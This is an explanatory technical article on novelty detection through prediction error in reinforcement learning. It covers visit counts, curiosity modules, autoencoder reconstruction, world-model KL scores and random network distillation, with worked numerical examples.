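# Novelty detection through prediction error in reinforcement learning agents

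## What prediction error says about familiarity

Novelty detection through prediction error is a family of methods for estimating how familiar a situation is to a reinforcement learning agent, a program that learns by trial and error. Besides the part that chooses actions, the agent has a learned model that predicts or reconstructs something about each situation. The size of the model's error is used as a *novelty score*. A situation with a high score is probably unlike the agent's past experience, while one with a low score probably resembles it. Engineers use these scores to reward an agent for exploring, to keep it near familiar situations, or to stop it or hand control to a safer policy when a situation is too unfamiliar.

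Prediction error can indicate novelty because learned models usually make larger errors on unfamiliar inputs. But a model can also make large errors on inputs the agent has seen many times, and much of the research on prediction-error scores is about telling these two cases apart.

### The agent and its model

For a robot in a maze, the *state* is its full situation: where it stands, which doors are locked, and what it carries. The *observation* is only what reaches its sensors, such as a camera image of the corridor ahead. Murphy (2025) points out in *Reinforcement Learning* that the two differ, since one image of a door may fit many places in a maze, but that many papers assume they are the same and write "state" for both. An *action* is a turn or a step forward. The *policy* is the rule, now usually a neural network, that picks the action.

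After each action, the environment gives the agent a new observation and a *reward*, a number such as 1 at the exit and 0 everywhere else. Training adjusts the policy to raise the *return*, the sum of future rewards, each multiplied by a discount factor once for every step of delay. In Murphy's example, the factor is 0.99, so a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 from 15 steps away and 0.84 from 17.

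A robot that has never found the exit has received only zero rewards, so it has no reward signal to learn from. Designers therefore add an *intrinsic reward*, which the agent computes for itself, to the *task reward* from the environment. Novelty is an obvious candidate for the intrinsic reward because measuring it requires no knowledge of the task. Every step also provides new data for measuring it, namely what the robot saw, what it did, and what it saw next. Designers can use this data to train a *world model*, which predicts the next observation from the history and the action. Many world models first compress each image into a short list of numbers, the *latent state*, and predict the next latent state instead of the next image.

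### Counting visits, and why it fails on images

The simplest novelty score needs no model. The agent keeps a table of how many times it has visited each state and adds a bonus of 1/n or 1/√n to its reward, where n is the number of visits to the current state. Under the square-root rule, the bonus is 1 on the first visit, 0.5 on the fourth and 0.1 on the hundredth. *Count-Based Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) traces exploration bonuses back to Dyna-Q+, a 1990 algorithm that based the bonus on the time since the last visit instead of the number of visits.

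*Flipping Coins to Estimate Pseudocounts for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that count bonuses also guarantee near-optimal policies, even in very random environments, and that nobody has an equivalent result for prediction error.

A table of visit counts stops being useful once the input is a camera image. Jaegle, Mehrpour and Rust (2019), in *Visual novelty, curiosity, and intrinsic reward in machine learning and the brain*, describe two difficulties. One place looks different from every angle, so the agent must first work out which images show the same state. Even then, there are far too many states to visit them all. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, observe that most states get one visit at most, and a table of zeros and ones cannot usefully rank them. The agent needs a score that rates a new corridor as mostly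 familiar if it looks like fifty corridors the agent has already seen.

One repair is to infer the counts from a density model, which assigns each image a probability. The agent trains the model one more step on the same image and measures how far that probability rises. A large rise means the image was new to the model. *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2019) gives the *pseudo-count* as roughly 1/(ρ′/ρ − 1), where ρ is the probability before the update and ρ′ the probability after it. If ρ goes from 0.010 to 0.011, the ratio is 1.1, the pseudo-count is 10, and the square-root bonus is about 0.32. The density model must train exactly once on every visit, which rules out the usual practice of training in batches.

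Prediction error gives a similar measure of familiarity by simpler means. Training adjusts a network's parameters in small steps that reduce the error on the current examples. Because all inputs share those parameters, an improvement on one image carries over to similar images but mostly not to dissimilar ones. This works even if the task is pointless, such as learning to output zero, which Burda and colleagues mention. Training pushes the output towards zero in places the agent has visited, while the output elsewhere is still arbitrary.

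"Exploration by Random Network Distillation" reports a small test of the principle on handwritten digits. In random network distillation, one network learns to copy the outputs of a second, fixed network with random parameters. The training images in this test were zeros mixed with one other digit, in varying proportions but always with the same total. The more examples of the other digit the training set held, the smaller the network's error on fresh images of that digit. The error therefore behaved rather like a count, even for images that were not in the training set, for which a table of counts would have no entries.

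Prediction error is only a rough measure of how often an agent has visited a state. Unlike a visit count in a table, an error value can be interpreted only by comparing it with other errors from the same model, and no formula gives the rate at which it should fall with repeated visits.

### Three ways to measure the error

Suppose a door in the maze opens at random on half of all tries, but the robot's world model so far gives "open" a probability of 0.8. The robot pushes the door, and it stays shut.

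*Squared error* is the squared distance between prediction and outcome. If "open" is coded as 1 and "shut" as 0, a prediction of 0.8 followed by the outcome "shut" gives a squared error of (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64. For an image, the model adds up the squared errors over all pixels or features.

*Negative log-probability* depends on the probability the model assigned to what happened. "Shut" had a probability of 0.2, so its score is −ln 0.2 ≈ 1.61. An outcome assigned a probability of 1 would score 0.

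The *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* compares two predictions. Suppose that after more tries the model's prediction has moved from 0.8 to 0.5. The divergence of the new prediction from the old is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.8) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.2) = 0.22. The result depends on the order of the predictions. Murphy puts the updated one first, while *A taxonomy of surprise definitions* (Modirshanechi, Brea and Gerstner, 2022) puts the earlier one first, which gives 0.19 here.

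Squared error and negative log-probability are often interchangeable. Modirshanechi and colleagues repeat a proof that they rank events identically when the model's predictions are Gaussian with a fixed standard deviation that is the same in every direction. If the standard deviation varies between predictions, the rankings can differ. An error of 3 units always has a squared error of 9, but its negative log-probability is 5.4 if the predicted standard deviation is 1 and 3.3 if it is 10.

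The divergence measures how much the model changed, whereas squared error and negative log-probability measure how wrong it was. Once the model has settled on 0.5 for the door, the divergence is zero, but squared error is still 0.25 on every push and negative log-probability is still 0.69. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) reports the same behaviour in a small test environment, where an agent rewarded with either error measure keeps receiving reward for randomness it has already learned.

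The divergence between old and new beliefs can also miss odd events. Barto, Mirolli and Baldassarre (2013), in *Novelty or Surprise?*, discuss an observer who considers only two theories of the world and then sees something very unlikely under both. The evidence favours neither theory, so the observer's beliefs hardly change and the divergence stays small.

### Four causes of a large error

Burda and colleagues list four reasons why a prediction error may be high, and only one of them is novelty.

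The cause of prediction error that matters for familiarity is too little data. When a robot enters a wing of a maze for the first time, its model predicts badly because it has trained on nothing similar. Statisticians call uncertainty that comes from a lack of data *epistemic uncertainty*, and more experience removes it.

The next cause of prediction error is *randomness* in the world, as with the half-open door or a coin toss. This is called *aleatoric uncertainty*, and no amount of experience removes it. An agent rewarded for raw prediction error may stay in front of a source of randomness, which researchers call the noisy-TV problem.

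Prediction error can also arise because the model *lacks information or capacity*. Suppose a door opens whenever the robot carries a key, but the model receives only the camera image, in which the key does not appear. The model cannot predict the door even though the door is not random. A model can also have all the information but be too small to use it, like a tiny network trained to reproduce a detailed mural. This cause fits poorly into the usual division between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty, because the world is not random and further visits, which supply more data of the same sort, will not remove the error.

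The last source of error is *incomplete training*, where the network could represent a good predictor but the optimisation has not found it. The robot may have walked a corridor five hundred times and still get a high score there.

In practice, the causes of prediction error occur together and are hard to separate, as the chance door shows. If the true probability is 0.5 and the model predicts 0.8, the average negative log-probability is 0.916. Of this, 0.693 comes from the randomness of the door and 0.223 is the KL divergence between the truth and the model. Squared error splits the same way, with 0.34 dividing into 0.25 and 0.09. Learning can remove only the smaller part, but the agent observes the total and cannot compute the split without the true probability, which it does not know. Even the removable part does not isolate novelty, since it could come from too few tries, too small a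 network or unfinished training. Error from a missing key falls in the part that looks permanent, because that door is unpredictable from the camera image alone.

### Novelty, surprise and uncertainty

Papers on this subject use "novelty" and "surprise" almost interchangeably, and Barto and colleagues wrote their article to criticize this. In their account, something is *novel* if a search of memory finds nothing close enough to it, and *surprising* if it contradicts what was predicted.

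*Novelty is not surprise* (Xu, Modirshanechi and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment that separates novelty from surprise. Twelve people searched for a goal picture. Each of the ten other pictures had four buttons under it, and clicking one brought up another picture. After five successful searches, the experimenters swapped two of the pictures without telling the participants. The participants knew both pictures well by then, but clicks that had always led to one now led to the other.

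The study defines novelty and surprise differently. Novelty is the negative logarithm of how often a picture has appeared, so a picture seen 40 times in 400 steps scores about 2.3 and one not seen in those steps about 6.0, regardless of what came just before. Surprise depends on how probable a picture is after a particular click, and it rose sharply at the swap. The two also seemed to affect behavior differently. Before participants first found the goal, novelty-seeking explained their exploration better than surprise-seeking or uncertainty-seeking did, while surprise sped up their relearning. These behavioral findings come from only twelve participants, but the distinction between novelty and surprise does not depend on them.

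*Uncertainty* is also different, because it exists before the outcome. A robot about to push the chance door for the thousandth time is as uncertain as it can be about a yes-or-no event, even though the door is not novel.

Whether a prediction error measures surprise or novelty depends on what the model predicts. If familiar pictures appeared in an unexpected order, a world model that forecasts the next observation from the current one and the action would make an error, so its error measures surprise. A model that only reconstructs the current picture would show no extra error, so its error is closer to a measure of novelty. *Integrating Novelty and Surprise for Experience Prioritization and Exploration* (2026) treats the two as complementary and combines them.

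However, neither kind of model has a memory in the sense used by Barto and colleagues, who point out that an event that happened once may be vivid and instantly recognisable. A network that learns in small steps may still predict such an event poorly the second time it occurs, and the tenth, and so keep scoring it as new.

### What the designer has to decide

A designer using such a score has to choose what the model predicts: the next observation, some features of it, a copy of the present one, or something more artificial. That choice determines which of the four causes can contribute to the error. For example, a model that only copies the present image doesn't have to predict whether a door will open at random.

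The designer must also decide whether a high score should attract the agent or deter it. To make the agent seek unfamiliar states, the designer adds the score to the task reward, giving r = e + βi, where e is the task reward, i the score and β a weight. Subtracting βi instead makes the agent avoid them. If e = 1, i = 0.4 and β = 0.5, the agent receives 1.2 with addition and 0.8 with subtraction. Subtraction is common in offline reinforcement learning, where the agent learns from a fixed set of recorded experience and cannot collect new data to check a doubtful prediction. Murphy describes one method that subtracts a multiple of the model's estimated uncertainty from the reward, and another that sends the simulated agent to a low-reward dead end once the uncertainty is large enough.

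An *alarm* compares the novelty score with a threshold, without changing the reward. If the score exceeds the threshold, the agent stops or a safer policy takes over. Barto and colleagues note that engineers treat an image classifier's answers as unreliable when the input is unlike the training examples, and the reasoning behind the alarm is the same.

Errors in the novelty score have different effects depending on how the score is used. When randomness alone produces a high score, an explorer gets stuck at the door with a random outcome, a cautious agent avoids a door it may need, and an alarm goes off for no reason. When a state the agent has never met gets a low score, an explorer misses part of the maze. This second error is worse for the cautious agent and the alarm, because the policy keeps running unchecked where nobody has reason to trust it.

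## Choosing what the model predicts: observations, features or reconstructions

The maze robot's model can be trained to predict the next camera image, a short numerical summary of that image, the image the robot already has, or the world model's own latent state. The error score is nearly always a squared distance or a KL divergence whichever target the designer picks, but the choice of target determines which events raise the score.

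### Predicting the next image

Schmidhuber (1991), in *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, describes a scheme that many later ones build on. The agent receives a reward whenever its world model mispredicts the next observation. As the model improves with practice, the reward for a given situation shrinks, so the agent gets "bored" and turns to parts of the environment that the model still predicts badly.

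Let x be the current observation, a the action, x′ the next observation and f the model. Training reduces ‖f(x, a) − x′‖², the squared distance between the predicted and actual next observations, and the agent receives this error as its intrinsic reward.

*Surprise-Based Intrinsic Motivation for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) defines the ideal reward as the KL divergence between the true dynamics and the model, which should be larger in unfamiliar places. Computing this requires knowing the true dynamics, so the paper instead uses the negative log-probability the model assigned to what happened. This reward also includes the randomness of the world, which raises the average reward for the chance door from 0.223 to 0.916.

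Schmidhuber had already noticed this problem, and his paper goes on to propose a reward for the model's improvement instead.

Camera images cause another problem, unrelated to randomness, because squared error gives every pixel the same weight. Suppose the robot's image has 84 by 84 grey pixels, 7,056 in all, with values from 0 to 1. A key has appeared on the floor, covering 16 pixels, and the model is wrong by 0.8 in each, which adds 16 × 0.64 = 10.2 to the error. The wallpaper is intricate, so the model is also wrong by 0.05 in each of the other 7,040 pixels, which adds 17.6. The total error would therefore be higher for a corridor with this wallpaper and no key than for a plain corridor with a key.

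Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, give the example of an agent watching leaves move in a breeze. The agent can't realistically predict each leaf's position, so the pixel error stays high, even though the leaves don't affect what the agent does. The survey *Intrinsically-Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2022) warns that pixel error may also give every state the same bonus, which leaves the agent with no reason to seek out one state over another.

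*Curiosity-Critic* (2026) describes a line of later work as the 1991 reward with a different error measure. These later methods usually keep the squared distance but compute it on something other than pixels.

### Predicting features that depend on the agent's actions

Pathak and colleagues wanted a summary of the image that would omit irrelevant details such as moving leaves. Their *intrinsic curiosity module* learns this summary through a side task, predicting which action the agent took between two consecutive observations.

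The module starts with an encoder, φ, which turns each observation into 288 numbers called *features*. In the experiments, each observation is a stack of four grey frames of 42 by 42 pixels, or 7,056 values, so there is about one feature for every 25 input values.

An *inverse network* receives φ(x) and φ(x′) and outputs a probability for each possible action. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the action the agent took. This loss also trains the encoder, which learns to keep information that helps identify the action. When the robot turns left, the corridor shifts to the right in the image, so the positions of the walls are useful. The robot's actions don't affect how the leaves outside a window move, so the loss doesn't train the encoder to record them.

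A *forward network* predicts φ(x′) from φ(x) and the action. Its loss is ½‖φ̂ − φ(x′)‖², where φ̂ is the prediction. The novelty score is this loss multiplied by a scaling constant η.

If the encoder produced two features instead of 288, the forward network might predict (0.9, 0.2) and the encoder might then produce (0.4, 0.2). The forward loss would be ½ × 0.5² = 0.125. If the inverse network gave the true action a probability of 0.7, its loss would be −ln 0.7 ≈ 0.36. Pathak and colleagues weight the inverse loss by 0.8 and the forward loss by 0.2, which gives a total of 0.31. The agent's reward comes only from the forward error.

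The inverse task also stops the encoder from turning every image into the same numbers. An encoder trained only to make prediction easy could do this. The forward network would then make no errors, and every state would score zero for novelty.

The main test was a search for a vest in nine connected rooms of the video game Doom. The agent received a reward of 1 only for finding the vest, and each attempt ended after at most 2,100 steps. From the hardest starting room, the ideal route took about 350 steps. An agent with no intrinsic reward never succeeded from there, nor did one rewarded for errors in predicting pixels. With the curiosity module, 66% of training runs ended in a perfect score, presumably two out of three, since the researchers made three runs per method.

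A second test, which started agents in a room about 270 steps from the vest, gives better evidence about the cause. The pixel-error agent and the agent with the curiosity module did about equally well with the normal image. When the researchers replaced 40% of the image with white noise, the agent with the module still reached a perfect score, but the pixel-error agent struggled. As a check, they tried random numbers as the intrinsic reward, and none of those agents found the vest.

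The white noise did not depend on the agent's actions, and the inverse task handles that kind of noise best. Pathak and colleagues conclude that their agent will get no reward for inherently unpredictable states, but this follows only if the unpredictability is unrelated to the agent's actions. Suppose the maze's chance door moves only when the robot pushes it. An open door is then good evidence of a push, so the encoder keeps information about the door, and the door's randomness raises the score.

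The features can also omit too much. Pathak and colleagues say that good features should cover things the agent cannot control but which can affect it, such as a vehicle with another driver. Their training task does not guarantee this, because the vehicle helps to identify the agent's last action only if it reacted to that action. Otherwise, the encoder may leave the vehicle out, and an agent that relied on this score to notice unfamiliar traffic could miss it.

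### Rebuilding the current image

An *autoencoder* uses only the current image x, without an action or a next image. Its encoder compresses x into a short code z, and its decoder turns z back into a copy, x̂. Training reduces the average squared difference between x and x̂, and the same difference serves as the novelty score.

The error is informative because the code is short. A short code cannot hold an arbitrary image, so the network has to learn to encode regularities in the images the robot has seen, such as straight walls and grey floors. Its reconstruction of an image without those regularities tends to be blurred or wrong. If the code had room for every pixel, the network could copy any image, familiar or not. In *Learning to See through Action*, Zarifis, Filntisis and colleagues (2026) leave out the shortcut connections that many image networks have between encoder and decoder, so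 that all the information has to pass through the code.

Designers also compare the image with its copy in different ways. Mean squared error is the most common choice, according to *Bounding Distributional Shifts in World Modeling through Novelty Detection* (2025), which applies an autoencoder to a world model's latent states instead of to images. When applied to images, mean squared error also has the wallpaper problem. *Integrating Novelty and Surprise for Experience Prioritization and Exploration* uses 1 − SSIM, where SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares local patterns of brightness and contrast. A perfect copy has an SSIM of 1, so its score is 0. Zarifis and colleagues combine the pixel error with a *perceptual* term, which compares the two images using features from another network.

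A *variational autoencoder* can score novelty without using the copy. Its encoder turns each image into a probability distribution over codes, usually a Gaussian, and training keeps these distributions near a fixed *prior*, usually a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. *LLM-Driven Intrinsic Motivation for Sparse Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an agent whose reward is the KL divergence of the code's distribution from the prior. For a code of one number with standard deviation 1, the divergence is half the squared mean, so a mean of 0 scores 0 and a mean of 2 scores 2. This is a doubtful measure of familiarity, because a code whose distribution always matched the prior would carry no information about the image. A working autoencoder must therefore give even familiar images distributions that differ from the prior.

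Reconstruction error depends only on appearance, which is enough for some purposes, such as recognizing a familiar environment. *Continual Reinforcement Learning via Autoencoder-Driven Task and New Environment Recognition* (2025) uses a separate autoencoder for each environment the agent knows, three grid worlds in its example. The agent selects the environment whose autoencoder has the smallest error and loads the matching policy. If every error is too large, it treats the environment as new.

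Reconstruction error is not enough to detect novelty when familiar images appear in an unexpected order, as the swapped pictures did. Zarifis and colleagues found a similar limitation with a simulated robot arm that gathers its own training images. The arm is rewarded for an autoencoder's error in reconstructing each new image and for a world model's error in predicting that image's code from the previous code, the action and a memory of earlier steps. In an example episode with loose objects in the scene, the world model's error tended to rise while the arm was moving an object, but the autoencoder's error showed no such relation.

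To compare the rewards, the researchers let each version of the arm explore for 10 million steps and then tested how well its autoencoder rebuilt 3,000 independently generated images.

| Reward for the arm | Mean squared error on the test images |
|---|---|
| None (random movement) | 4.08 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Autoencoder error | 3.24 × 10⁻⁴ |
| World-model error | 3.12 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Both, uncorrected | 3.02 × 10⁻⁴ |
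| Both, with world-model error measured against its expected level | 2.77 × 10⁻⁴ |

The last row is 14.5% below the autoencoder-only row. When the researchers repeated the main experiments with three random seeds, the standard deviation was 1.8% of the mean for autoencoder error alone and 4.1% for the corrected combination. The 3.7% advantage of world-model error alone could therefore be due to chance, while the 14.5% difference is less likely to be. The test measures image reconstruction, so it does not show that the arm became better at any task.

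The uncorrected version also had the side effect of teaching the arm to make large, jerky movements, because large movements change the code more than small ones and are harder to predict. The prediction errors partly reflected the size of the action, which has little to do with how unfamiliar the result was.

### Comparing the latent state before and after the image

A world model can predict its latent state before the new image arrives, then revise that state once it has the image. The size of the revision is another novelty score. *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2020) gives the clearest example, DreamerV2, an agent that learns its behaviour entirely inside a learned world model.

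At each step, DreamerV2 first updates a summary of the past, h, from the previous summary, the previous latent state and the last action. It computes the *prior*, a probability distribution over the current latent state z, from h alone. It then computes the *posterior*, a second distribution over z, from h and the camera image x. Because the prior is predicted from the agent's history, it changes at every step, unlike the fixed prior of a variational autoencoder.

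The latent state in DreamerV2 is a list of categorical variables, each of which takes one of a fixed set of values. Suppose one of them represents whether the door in front of the robot is open. After the robot pushes the door, the prior assigns a probability of 0.8 to "open" and 0.2 to "shut". The image shows a shut door, so the posterior assigns 0.01 to "open" and 0.99 to "shut". The KL divergence of the posterior from the prior is 0.01 ln(0.01/0.8) + 0.99 ln(0.99/0.2) ≈ 1.54. If the prior had already been 0.01 and 0.99, the divergence would have been 0.

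This divergence is one of four terms in DreamerV2's training loss. The others are the negative log-probabilities of the image, the reward and a signal for whether the episode continues, all predicted from h and z. Minimizing the KL term trains the prior to predict the posterior and also removes detail from the posterior that the prior could not predict. Hafner and colleagues weight the first effect at 0.8 and the second at 0.2 because they want to avoid pulling the posterior towards a prior that has barely trained.

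DreamerV2 uses the divergence only for training. In *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models*, Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues (2025) use it as a novelty score for a trained agent. They train DreamerV2 in one environment and then change that environment, for example by adding lava to a grid world or making the cars in the Atari game Freeway invisible. The prior still reflects the old environment, while the posterior is computed using the new images, so the divergence between them grows. They also derive a rule for when the divergence should trigger an alarm.

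Mazzaglia, Catal and colleagues (2021) use the same kind of gap as a reward in *Curiosity-Driven Exploration via Latent Bayesian Surprise*. Their prior depends on the current state and action, and their posterior also depends on the next state. In one test, they divided the possible states of a simulated running robot into 100 regions and counted how many each agent visited. Their agent reached about 73, compared with about 60 for an agent using the intrinsic curiosity module and 17 for one that moved at random.

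How this score handles randomness is less clear. Mazzaglia and colleagues argue that a random transition should score low because it brings no new information to update the agent's beliefs. For the chance door, that is true of beliefs about the odds but not of beliefs about the door's present position. A well-trained prior gives "open" a probability of 0.5, and the image then shows whether the door is open, so the divergence is about 0.64 on every push. It can fall only if the latent state stops recording the door's position.

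The KL term pushes in that direction, and Mazzaglia and colleagues report results consistent with this. In a small test with pictures of digits, a zero always led to a one, while a one led to a random digit from two to nine. By the end of training, their score was about the same for both transitions, whereas the curiosity module's score stayed higher for the random one. But a latent state that has dropped the door because it was unpredictable is also unlikely to show that the door has begun to behave differently.

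### The 2018 comparison of feature spaces

The largest early comparison of prediction targets was *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents in 54 environments: 48 Atari games, Super Mario Bros., two simulated robot tasks, a two-player version of Pong and two 3D mazes. In the main experiments, the agents' only reward was the squared error of a forward model, ‖f(x, a) − φ(x′)‖². The researchers also withheld the end-of-game signal, because an agent can score well in some games just by trying to stay alive.

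"Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning" compares four choices of φ, the function that turns an observation into the representation the model predicts. φ can leave the image unchanged, pass it through a network with fixed random parameters, use the curiosity module's inverse-dynamics features, or encode it with a variational autoencoder. Even with the autoencoder, the agent is rewarded for error in predicting the next observation's representation, not for reconstruction error.

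"Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning" says that good features should be compact, sufficient and stable. *Compact* features are few in number and leave out irrelevant detail. *Sufficient* features contain everything important. *Stable* features do not change during training. If the encoder keeps learning, it gives old images new features, which the forward model then has to learn again. A corridor the robot knows well can then get a high novelty score just because its features changed.

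| Target | Stable | Compact | Sufficient | Result on eight Atari games and Mario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | Yes | No | Yes | Poor throughout |
| Random features | Yes | Maybe | Maybe | Good, sometimes better than learned features |
| Inverse-dynamics features | No | Yes | Maybe | Good |
| Autoencoder features | No | Yes | Yes | No better than the two above, and somewhat unstable |

No target has all three properties. Burda and colleagues compared all four targets only on the nine games in the table, with three runs each. They then tested the two best, random and inverse-dynamics features, on the full set of 48 Atari games. The agent with inverse-dynamics features beat a randomly acting agent in 75% of the games, and the one with random features did so in 70%. A caption in the same paper gives the figures as about 71% and 67% for most of training. Inverse-dynamics features beat random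 features in only 55% of the games.

Learned features did better when the scenery changed. Burda and colleagues trained agents on the first level of Mario and moved them to later ones. Both kinds of features gave a head start on the second level, which looks similar to the first. On the third, where the colours change from day to night, only the agent with inverse-dynamics features benefited from the earlier training. The researchers caution that this result needs testing in many more environments.

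In the mazes, the agent had to cross nine rooms to reach a goal and received a task reward only on arrival. It never reached the goal without curiosity, but with curiosity based on either kind of features it usually learned to reach it every time. A television with random channels drastically slowed learning with both kinds.

The study measured performance by game score, which reflects familiarity only indirectly. Burda and colleagues suggest that game designers lead players from one new thing to the next and reward them along the way, so an agent that seeks novelty also earns points. This did not happen in Atlantis and Ice Hockey, which they name as cases where curiosity worked badly. The results are therefore good evidence against using pixels as the prediction target when exploring such games, but they do not show which error best matches how many times an agent has seen something.

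The comparison also left out the gap between prior and posterior. Mazzaglia and colleagues tested it in 2021 on the same nine games, reusing the 2018 results for the other agents, and their agent had the best average final score in five. Their model also predicted random features, so the gain came from changing how novelty was measured rather than from better features.

### What agents used in 2025 and 2026

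Newer agents often predict in a latent space that the policy also uses. In "Integrating Novelty and Surprise for Experience Prioritization and Exploration", one autoencoder supplies the code from which the agent chooses its actions. Several forward models predict the next code, and the squared error of their average prediction is the *surprise* score. The agent adds this to the reconstruction score, 1 − SSIM, without weighting either. The reconstruction score cannot exceed 2, but the squared error has no upper limit and depends on the scale of the code, so their balance can shift as the encoder learns. Zarifis and colleagues give each error its own weight. They also compare the predicted code with the actual code, and the decoded prediction with the decoded actual code, so that the autoencoder's errors do not count as errors in predicting the dynamics.

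The 2017 design is still used, including outside video games. *CIG-RL* (2026) applies it to source term estimation, which means locating a release such as a gas leak and estimating its strength from scattered sensor readings. Its agent has the same encoder, forward network and inverse network, but their input is a summary of the agent's current beliefs about the source. A large prediction error therefore indicates an unfamiliar change in those beliefs.

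Some agents built on vision-language models, which process both images and text, also use prediction error. In *What You Think is What You See* (2026), a small network called a projector learns to match visual features, and its error is the agent's intrinsic reward. The projector learns so fast that the reward vanishes before the visual encoder has finished adapting. The method therefore resets the projector to random parameters whenever its error stops changing. The error then jumps, and the agent returns to states it already knows. This may help exploration, but right after a reset, a high error does not indicate an unfamiliar state.

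Predicting features instead of pixels does not guarantee that the features are relevant to the task. *Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric* (2026) still lists forward-model error among the novelty signals that task-irrelevant visual factors can dominate.

Some newer world models no longer reconstruct images, which limits the choice of novelty score. *R2-Dreamer* (2026) and *Dreamer-CDP* (2026) start from DreamerV3, the successor to DreamerV2, and train it to match internal representations of the image instead. *Next Embedding Prediction Makes World Models Stronger* (2026) predicts the encoder's output for the next image. With the same computing budget and model size, its agent outperformed DreamerV3 on four Rooms tasks. The researchers wanted to improve control, not novelty detection, but a model without a decoder has no reconstructed image to compare with the camera's.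 The "Next Embedding Prediction" agent keeps the term that compares prior and posterior, so a designer could still use that gap as a score.

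## Using a fixed random network as the prediction target

*Random network distillation* (RND), which Burda and colleagues introduced in 2018, trains the model to predict the output of a neural network whose random parameters never change. Unlike pixels, features and latent states, which all describe something about the robot's surroundings, this output has no meaning of its own. RND became known for its results on Atari games in which rewards are rare, and designers also use it to keep agents that learn from recorded data close to that data.

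### How random network distillation works

The *target network*, f, turns an image x into a list of numbers. The designer sets its parameters at random and freezes them. The *predictor network*, f̂, receives the same image and outputs a list of the same length. Training adjusts only the predictor, to match the target's outputs on images the agent has seen. The novelty score is the squared distance between the two lists, ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖². If the target outputs (0.3, −1.1) for an image and the predictor outputs (0.1, −0.8), the score is 0.2² + 0.3² = 0.13.

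The target and predictor networks can be small. *Uncertainty-Gated Exploration Noise Suppresses Task Collapse in Online RL Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses 720 inputs, 256 hidden units and 128 outputs for each, or about 217,000 parameters per network.

In Burda and colleagues' main experiments, training ran as follows:

1. An agent acting at random takes a small number of steps, which provide initial statistics for scaling the images.
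2. The agent plays 128 copies of the game in parallel for 128 steps each. After every action, it computes the score of the new image with the current predictor.
3. The agent makes four training passes over this data. They update the policy to raise its return and the predictor to lower its error.
4. The agent discards the data and returns to step 2 with the new policy and predictor.

Because the predictor does not change during step 2, a robot that enters a new room ten times in one round gets a high score all ten times. A score based on visit counts would fall over those ten visits.

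The predictor also must not learn too fast, or the reward for a new room disappears before the policy has learned to go there. When Burda and colleagues went from 32 copies of the game to 128, they trained the predictor on a random quarter of the data to keep the reward from fading sooner. The designer therefore partly controls how quickly a place becomes familiar.

RND can also be used on inputs other than images. *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR* (2026) applies it to a language model being trained on mathematics problems. It computes the novelty score from the model's hidden states, with a separate small target and predictor for each layer used, and keeps the targets frozen for the entire run. Using several intermediate layers gave a cleaner signal than using the last layer alone.

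### Which causes of error it removes

RND removes two of the four causes of a large prediction error: randomness in what the model has to predict, and a lack of information or capacity.

When an agent pushes a door that opens at random, a world model has to predict whether it will open, so its error never disappears. Random network distillation (RND) computes its score from the image after the push, so it doesn't have to predict the outcome. The target network is fixed, so its output for an image of the open door never changes, and neither does its output for an image of the shut door. With enough training, the predictor can match both outputs, and the score falls towards zero.

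Missing information doesn't cause prediction error because the target and the predictor receive the same input. If a key does not appear in the image, it can't affect the target's output. The designer can also avoid error from limited capacity by giving the predictor the same architecture as the target, since the predictor can then match the target exactly by having the same parameters. Burda and colleagues point out that an autoencoder also avoids randomness in the target but not necessarily the capacity problem. Its short code may be too small to represent a detailed image, however often the robot sees it.

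Too little data and incomplete training can still cause prediction error in RND, and RND does not remove randomness in its own input. A television showing static produces an image that the robot has never seen before. The target's output for that image is fixed, but the predictor has not been trained on it, so the novelty score falls only if training on earlier static generalizes to the new image. RND should therefore work better with a door that has two positions than with static that never repeats.

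Like reconstruction error, the RND score doesn't measure how unusual a transition is, so a door that suddenly stops opening gets a low score if the robot has seen plenty of shut doors.

### Why the inputs need normalising

The frozen target can't adapt to the scale of its inputs, as most networks can during training. Burda and colleagues warn that unless the inputs are normalised, the target's outputs may hardly vary and carry little information about the images. The predictor could then come close to the target everywhere by outputting nearly the same numbers each time, so new rooms would score as familiar.

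The random network distillation (RND) agent keeps a running mean and standard deviation for every pixel. It subtracts the mean, divides by the standard deviation, and clips the result to between −5 and 5. Both RND networks receive these values, while the policy receives raw pixel values divided by 255.

Suppose a pixel has averaged 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.02, because the light in the corridor hardly changes. A value of 0.52 becomes (0.52 − 0.50)/0.02 = 1, so an ordinary change in this pixel counts as much as an ordinary change in any other. If a bright key appears and the pixel jumps to 0.90, the result is 20, which clipping reduces to 5. Clipping stops a few extreme pixels from dominating the target's output, but it also removes differences between extreme values, since 0.70 would become 5 too.

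The agent updates the normalisation statistics after every round. As they change, the same image produces different normalised values, so its target output can change even though the target network is frozen.

### The score follows generalisation

In Burda and colleagues' test on MNIST digits, the predictor's error on a digit fell as that digit's share of the training images rose, even though the test images were new to it. The predictor had generalized from similar images, but a predictor can also generalize too far and have low error on inputs unlike any it was trained on.

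In a small example, the input is two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and the fixed target is f(x) = x₁ − 2x₂. The predictor is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, with both weights starting at zero, and it trains only on the point (1, 0), where the target is 1. Training never changes w₂ because x₂ is 0 at that point. It raises w₁ until the error is zero, so the trained predictor outputs x₁.

| Point | In the training data | Target | Squared error before training | Squared error after training |
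|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | Yes | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | No | −2 | 4 | 4 |
| (2, 0) | No | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| (2, 1) | No | 0 | 0 | 4 |

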